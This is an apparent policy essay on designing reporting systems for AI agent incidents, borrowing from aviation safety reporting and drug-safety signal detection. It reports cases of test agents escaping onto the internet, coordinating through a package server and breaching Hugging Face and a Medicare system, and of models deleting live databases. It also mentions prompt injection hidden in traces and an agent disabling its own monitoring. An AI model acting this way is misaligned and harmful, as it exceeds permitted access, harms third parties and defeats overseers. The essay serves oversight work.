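In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed there in the same way. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting scheme in 1975 and found that pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports, with FAA funding.

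The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects reporters from penalties in three ways. First, reports go to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Second, the FAA sees only a version without names. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions, but they then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and remove dates and other identifying details or make them less specific. Third, FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on.

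The third barrier applies when the FAA learns about the violation some other way, such as from radar. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and not revealed a lack of competence. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report quickly. NASA has received about two million reports, but as with hospitals, a large number of reports doesn't prove that anyone is safer.

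The European Union both requires reporting and protects the reporter. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain others must report listed events within 72 hours of learning of them. Their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, normally, final results within three months. SAFE's follow-up deadlines are much the same. People may voluntarily report events that are not on the list.

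In exchange, the authorities keep names out of their databases. Employers may not punish staff over what a report contains, and governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach of the rules that they know about only from a report, though national criminal law still applies. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care.

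The European model suits control incidents better than the American one because companies are unlikely to report their most embarrassing events voluntarily. It would also reach the employees who see those events. On-call staff at OpenAI saw agents using the package server as a message board on 27 June and advised that the run could continue. If that event had been on a list of reportable events, and those employees had been personally required to report it and protected for doing so, a notice would have been due by 30 June, ten days before agents shared the Hugging Face credentials.

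Removing names from reports protects AI companies less well than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies training the most capable models. Anyone in the industry could identify the developer in a report about a thousand agents on a message board. NASA's method can conceal an engineer's identity, but the company's protection has to come from limits on what a regulator may do with the report.

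### Whether protection shields negligence

The obvious objection is that a company could leave a known vulnerability unfixed, wait for an agent to exploit it, and then escape punishment by reporting the incident. The victim would be no better off, and the company would have little reason to fix the next vulnerability.

Supporters of safe harbours can reply that the aviation rules already exclude much of this. The rules don't cover deliberate violations, and the American waiver isn't available to someone with a recent violation on record. They also protect only the report, so other evidence of the event can still be used. For example, if OpenAI's email couldn't be used as evidence, Services Australia's server logs still could.

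Another reply is that without protection the regulator would often know nothing about an incident. This argument is strong for the Medicare breach, which Services Australia doesn't seem to have noticed in the twelve weeks before OpenAI wrote, but weak for Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion, published an account and gone to the police before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

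None of these replies addresses the difference between a pilot and a company. A pilot shares the danger of a mistake, whereas a developer that tests agents with the safeguards off gets the results while strangers bear some of the risk. The prospect of a fine is one of the few things that make the developer consider those strangers. Aviation regulators seem to recognise this difference, since the protections described above are mostly for individuals and the FAA has a separate programme for airlines. An airline can avoid a fine by disclosing a violation before the FAA discovers it, stopping it at once and making a fix that the FAA accepts.

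A safe harbour for agent incidents could follow the same split. Employees who report in good faith would be safe from dismissal and penalties unless they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A company would be safe from a fine based on its own notice only if it sent the notice on time and hadn't left a fault unrepaired after an earlier warning. Victims could still claim compensation.

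This rule would not have been very generous in 2026. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have lost protection for the Medicare breach by waiting 29 days, and Anthropic would have lost it for the police tip by waiting nine. OpenAI would probably have had none for the Hugging Face breach either, since its staff had seen the agents' message board two weeks earlier. The rule is meant to encourage prompt notice, so it would have covered a company that found an event on Monday and wrote to the victim on Wednesday.

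Only a legislature can make most of these promises. SAFE's members can agree to keep a report confidential, but that can't stop a court from ordering them to produce it or a regulator from acting on it. If SAFE's government observers could read reports with companies' names on them, its members would have even less protection than NASA offers.

Outside researchers need legal protection because they may have broken a developer's terms of use to find the problem. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) notes that independent evaluation of AI lacks such protection, and offers wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. A developer can protect researchers, at least from its own lawsuits, without waiting for legislation.

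### Outside investigators

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face breach as outside researchers, are from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. No law required OpenAI to give them access.

Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which includes the most important events, the takeover of the package server and the breach itself. That period ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to connect the breach with its own tests, so OpenAI's account of that discovery is unconfirmed, as is its account of May. The investigation was also limited to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI is therefore still the only source on why the on-call staff let the run continue, which is at least as important for preventing another breach.

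A brief investigation with a fixed window is much better than none, and a wider window would have delayed findings that other companies needed quickly. A sensible agreement would start with a narrow window and let investigators extend it in either direction when the evidence points outside it. Investigators should also be able to question staff and publish what they asked for and didn't get.

Preparing material for outside reviewers can uncover incidents that an internal search missed. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff discovered in August, while assembling material to share with METR, that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months.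 Anthropic then widened its search to some 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million picked out by an automatic first pass and found nothing else as serious. Having a Claude model check other Claude models' conduct is a little uncomfortable, and an outside investigator could usefully read a sample of the transcripts it cleared.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that voluntary investigations aren't enough. It notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, and that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the industry. The left column summarises the brief's recommendations, and the right column estimates what each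 might have changed.

| Recommendation | Possible effect in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses compulsory | Governments might have heard in May about OpenAI's agents trying to reach the internet |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The Medicare breach, the false tip and the Hugging Face breach would all have been in scope |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigators could have examined May, and the decisions of OpenAI's staff |
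| Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator | Hugging Face might have known at once whose agents had broken in |
| Specify the data developers must preserve | Little at OpenAI, which still had its logs from May; perhaps more at PocketOS |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI might have written to Australia sooner, although it blames its wish for a complete account |
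| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers would have learned how the agents got out without depending on OpenAI's goodwill |

The second recommendation is the most urgent because the worst incidents have happened before release, when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. The first needs a narrow list of reportable incidents, or the regulator will receive too many reports of minor problems such as blocked hotel bookings. Tracing agents would help honest companies most. OpenAI could have labelled its agents' traffic, but an agent that gets onto the internet on its own may not carry the label, and a criminal would remove it.

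The third and sixth recommendations can conflict, since an engineer will be less candid with an investigator whose report may be used in court. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents independently of the FAA, and the law bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's accident report as evidence. The injured can still obtain the underlying facts and use them to argue their case. The same rule could apply to agent incidents, so that courts could use the traces as evidence but not the investigator's conclusions.

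## Turning reports into warnings and checking that the system works

Few incidents will get an independent investigation, and staff at the receiving body will spend only a few minutes on most reports. Suppose a small accounting firm reports that a coding agent deleted its clients' files from a storage service. The firm knows which agent it was using and roughly when the files disappeared, but little else.

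### The first day

The person who opens this report should start with the urgent fields of the first notice, which record whether the agent is still acting, whether its login still works, and whether anyone is about to delete the logs. A yes to any of these justifies a phone call the same day, even if the report later proves mistaken. The storage service should also hear about it at once, because it may be able to restore the files.

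The receiving body can grade the event's severity later the same day. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI companies have no common standard for sorting incidents by urgency, so an incident that one company calls "severe" may be "moderate" at another. The receiving body should therefore grade the event itself from the facts, rather than rely on the company's grade or the reporter's opinion. According to LWN, a news site about free software, the security reports sent to curl all came in labelled critical.

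Reports with errors can still be useful. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. They couldn't confirm 7, and the sources contradicted 2. In one of those 2, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A receiving body that rejected every report with a mistake would have lost nearly a third of these incidents.

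### Merging duplicates

The storage service or one of the accounting firm's clients may also report the deletion. Drug regulators receive duplicate reports like these in huge numbers. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, merged reports that matched on the drugs, the reactions, the patient's age and sex, and several other details. This reduced the main American drug database from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. Their rule treated a field left blank in both reports as a match, so it may have merged some separate cases.

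VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, shrank by only 7% under the same rule. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* cites an older estimate that 2.5% of VigiBase reports overall were duplicates, but 11% of those taken from published articles were. Many organisations screen the same journals, and each files its own report. Agent incidents that reach the news will probably be the most duplicated for the same reason.

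Software can suggest which reports to merge. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, trained a model that gives more weight to rare details, since two reports that share an unusual drug are more likely to concern the same patient than two that share paracetamol. For drugs, 54% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates, up from 41% with an earlier method. The new model found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set. At this level of accuracy, a person still needs to check each match.

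Very similar reports can also describe separate events. Vaccination campaigns produce many such reports, because similar people get the same injection within a few days. A faulty update to a popular coding agent could likewise delete 300 companies' files in one afternoon. The time of the delete command and the account it came from would help staff tell these cases apart.

Staff should link duplicate reports instead of deleting them, so that they can undo a wrong match. Kumar and colleagues did this when they merged 602 candidates into the 487 records of the Agent Incident Registry, which shows the candidates behind each record. But the registry gives each attack campaign one record, however many victims it had. A record for the faulty update would also need a field for the number of companies harmed.

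### The proportional reporting ratio

Once the receiving body has a few hundred merged reports, it can look for patterns that aren't visible in any single report. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes a simple method for this, developed using Britain's Yellow Card reports. The method compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for all other drugs. The next table applies it to an invented set of agent incidents.

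| | Deleted data | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports naming the storage service | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Reports naming other tools | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Deleted data appears in 15% of the storage service's reports and 5% of the others, so the ratio is 3:

(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 3

A ratio of 1 would mean deletions make up the same share of both groups. The 95% interval here is about 2.0 to 4.6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a consultation draft, flags a combination if it has at least 3 reports, a ratio above 2 and a chi-squared value above 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the tool and the type of harm were unrelated, and here it is about 27.

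The agency counts a drug only if the reporter marked it as suspect or interacting. If agent reports used the same roles, a tool that was merely available wouldn't be counted as a possible cause of the deletion.

Most flags don't reveal new problems. Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 recently launched drugs and got 481 flags in three years. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about and 13% were probably effects of the patients' illnesses. The other 17%, or about 80, needed further work. A small team can manage that many, and it is far fewer than all the reports on those drugs.

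A high ratio may only reflect what the tool is for, since a storage service holds more data that an agent could delete than a calendar does. Diabetes drugs present a similar problem, because diabetes itself increases the risk of an inflamed pancreas. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with the whole database and, where this bias is likely, adding a comparison with drugs for the same illness. Staff could therefore recalculate the ratio using only other storage services. They should also read the 30 reports. If these described only 12 separate deletions, the ratio would fall to 1.3, which chance could easily explain.

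A low ratio doesn't show that a tool is safe. Some events are also serious enough that one credible report justifies investigating without waiting for a ratio, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring.

### What publicity does to the numbers

In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found 6 reports of side effects a month before any news coverage, about 25 a month during a period of newspaper stories, and 79 a month while television news was covering the switch. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes mentioned, rose from less than one a month to 24. In France in the same year, a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox received wide coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects,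 42% of the country's total that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice ordinary symptoms and blame the drug. Agent incidents should be less prone to this, because worrying about a loss such as a deleted database doesn't cause it. Publicity would mostly bring in real incidents that people hadn't bothered to report, along with some losses unrelated to agents. The extra reports would help find victims, but for months the trend in reports wouldn't show whether incidents were becoming more common.

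Publicity about one tool can also hide a problem with another. Suppose a television programme about a rival service brings in 200 more reports of deleted data. Deletions now make up 250 of the 1,200 reports on other tools, and our storage service's ratio falls from 3 to 0.7, though the reports about it haven't changed. Drug safety specialists call this masking. To detect it, staff can recalculate the ratio without the publicised tool. They can also use the date of each event to spot a surge in reports of old cases.

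### Usage figures

The ratio uses only reports, so it can't show how often anything goes wrong. Suppose agents carried out 6 million tasks with the storage service and 10 million with all the other tools. The 30 deletions with the storage service and the 50 with the other tools would both come to 5 per million tasks. The storage service had a ratio of 3 only because people reported few other problems with it. With different usage figures, its deletion rate could be ten times that of the other tools.

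Turning counts into rates would take figures that only the companies have.

| Figure | Who could supply it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run, by product and model version | Deployer | The basic rate of reported harm |
| Commands sent to each tool, divided into reading, changing, deleting and paying | Deployer, and the tool provider if it can recognise agents | Comparing tools by how often agents could have done the same damage |
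| Share of tasks in which a person had to approve risky actions | Deployer | Checking whether approval goes with less harm |
| Training and test runs, and how many had internet access | Developer | Rates for incidents before release |
| Number of deployers using each model version | Developer | Knowing how many companies to warn |

The second row matters most for our example. Tasks that only read files give an agent no chance to delete one, so deletions per million delete commands would be a fairer comparison than deletions per million tasks.

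The public measures of agent use are much cruder. Companies may announce subscriber numbers, but one subscriber may never use the agent while another runs it all night. Download counts leave out hosted services and include automatic downloads. Developers charge many customers by the token, a fragment of text, but one long coding job can use more tokens than hundreds of hotel bookings. Kumar and colleagues had no usage figures, which is another reason not to treat their registry as a measure of risk.

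Companies can evidently count their agents' activity when they need to, since Anthropic knew that its search for break-ins had covered about 481 million transcripts. A better objection is that usage figures are commercially sensitive. The receiving body could collect them in confidence every three months and publish only the rates, or round the figures heavily. It could also compare a deployer's count of commands with the tool provider's. The rates would still include only reported harm, so they would be too low wherever people don't report.

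### False, malicious and machine-written reports

Maintainers of free software have already had several years of AI-written reports. The curl project paid people who found security flaws, which attracted reports of invented flaws. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg examines a report about a function that didn't exist and a crash that didn't happen. According to LWN, Stenberg tried a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning users, but they opened new accounts. The project ended the payments early in 2026.

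Then AI-written reports came back, and most were good. They are now accurate often enough that somebody has to read them, and each takes hours or days to assess. Several people often run the same tools and send the same finding. A receiving body should allow machine-written reports, which may soon be most of what it gets, but ask for details it can check, such as the time of the command and the account that sent it. The storage service can then confirm in a few minutes whether the deletion happened.

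People who send reports in bulk should do this checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If nobody checks the reports first, the recipient may stop accepting them. Google did this with some reports of flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). A government body for agent incidents couldn't do the same, because it would shut out victims too.

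*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers could flood a reporting system with malicious reports to distract regulators from a real incident. A company might also invent failures of a rival's tool. The paper suggests checking that a real person is behind each report, which is possible without revealing who it is. That would make flooding harder, but some frightened employees won't trust any identity check. Reports that skip the check should go into a slower queue, and a person should still read a sample of them.

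AI can help sort incoming reports. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a week and 20 of them are serious. A model that catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 67 reports, of which 18 are serious. Staff could read all 67 in a couple of days. But the model would miss two serious reports among the other 933. If staff also read 100 of those at random, they would find at least one of the two only about one week in five, so they would need months of results to learn what kinds of reports the model misses.

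Wang, Alam and colleagues had models from two companies label each incident independently, and a third model settled disagreements. The first two models agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.65 to 0.88 depending on the question. One of the researchers then checked the labels on 30 incidents and agreed with all of them, which is encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. Using rival companies' models is also sensible because nobody should have to trust a developer's model to grade complaints about that developer.

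The sorting model is also open to attack, because an incident report may contain the prompt injection that caused the incident. Text hidden in a trace could cause the model to mark the report as a duplicate. The model should have no tools and should not be able to close cases.

### Warnings, repairs and replies

By now the accounting firm's report is one of 30, and staff have found that most of the incidents happened because the storage service deletes files immediately when an agent requests it. They tell the storage provider, which can add a delay, and warn deployers whose agents use the service. A useful warning names the tool, the action, the damage and a temporary precaution, because general advice such as "Review your agents' permissions" is too vague to act on.

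Warnings to the agents themselves also seem to work better when they are specific. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and added a note after each tool reply. When the note named the hazard and its consequence, such as that running the tests would wipe the live database, harm fell for all five models tested, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Repeating the rule the agent was meant to follow didn't help much either.

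An easy way to use an incident report is to add a specific warning to the agent's scaffolding. A deployer could do this the day it hears of a hazard, months before a developer could retrain the model. But someone must first know about the hazard, and a warning is weaker than a barrier such as requiring a user to confirm actions. With that requirement, none of the five models caused harm in the rebuilt incidents, though real users may click "yes" without reading.

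The accounting firm should get a message whenever something important happens, in addition to its incident identifier. The last message should tell the firm what changed, or why nothing did, and invite it to write again if the repair doesn't work. A customer may notice a failed repair before the storage service does.

### Measures of whether the system works

The number of reports is a poor measure of success, for the reasons hospitals discovered. The following five measures would be more informative.

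| Measure | How to calculate it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known events captured | Collect events from other sources, such as court records and random samples of traces, and count how many the system already had | Staff learn of most serious events from the news |
| Time to detection | Days from the event until somebody noticed it | Victims keep noticing before the companies that run the agents |
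| Completeness of key fields | Share of full reports that give the model version, tools, permissions and autonomy | The same field is "unknown" in most reports year after year |
| Share of reports that led to a change | Incidents followed by a confirmed repair, divided by all incidents after merging | Most cases end with no action, or with a reminder to be careful |
| Recurrence of the same failure | Repeats after the warning went out, per million tasks if possible | A company that received the warning has the same failure again |

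To estimate the share of incidents that get reported, the receiving body could also run drills. With the agreement of a company's leaders, it could stage a harmless control incident without telling the staff on duty, then see whether it receives a notice.

Time to detection can get worse when the system improves, because a company's first search of its old logs will find events it missed for months. It would be fairer to group events by the month they happened and revise the figures as old cases turn up.

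How complete a report is depends partly on who files it. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 96% of reports in Japan's drug database, where doctors file most of them, included the patient's sex, compared with only 54% in the American database, where patients and other consumers are the largest group of reporters. An agent system that accepts reports from the public should therefore measure the completeness of company reports separately. Otherwise, it might raise its overall score by discouraging victims from reporting.

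A body with a target for the share of reports that lead to a change could meet it by counting trivial changes, so someone outside the body should check a sample of the changes it claims. The target should also be well below 100%, since many reports will concern faults that a company has already fixed.

Recurrence is the measure closest to the system's purpose, but a count of repeat incidents also falls when people stop reporting them. Tests that recreate past incidents avoid this problem because anyone can run them on a new model before its release. Running the whole set that Wang, Alam and colleagues built costs between $0.54 and $47. In their tests, five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. In matched versions without the hazard, the models caused the harm in at most 1% of runs.

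One of these rebuilt incidents was the widely publicized deletion at Replit in July 2025. More than a year later, the models still wiped the live database in about half of the runs. A product's own safeguards might have stopped them, but the models evidently hadn't learned to avoid the mistake.
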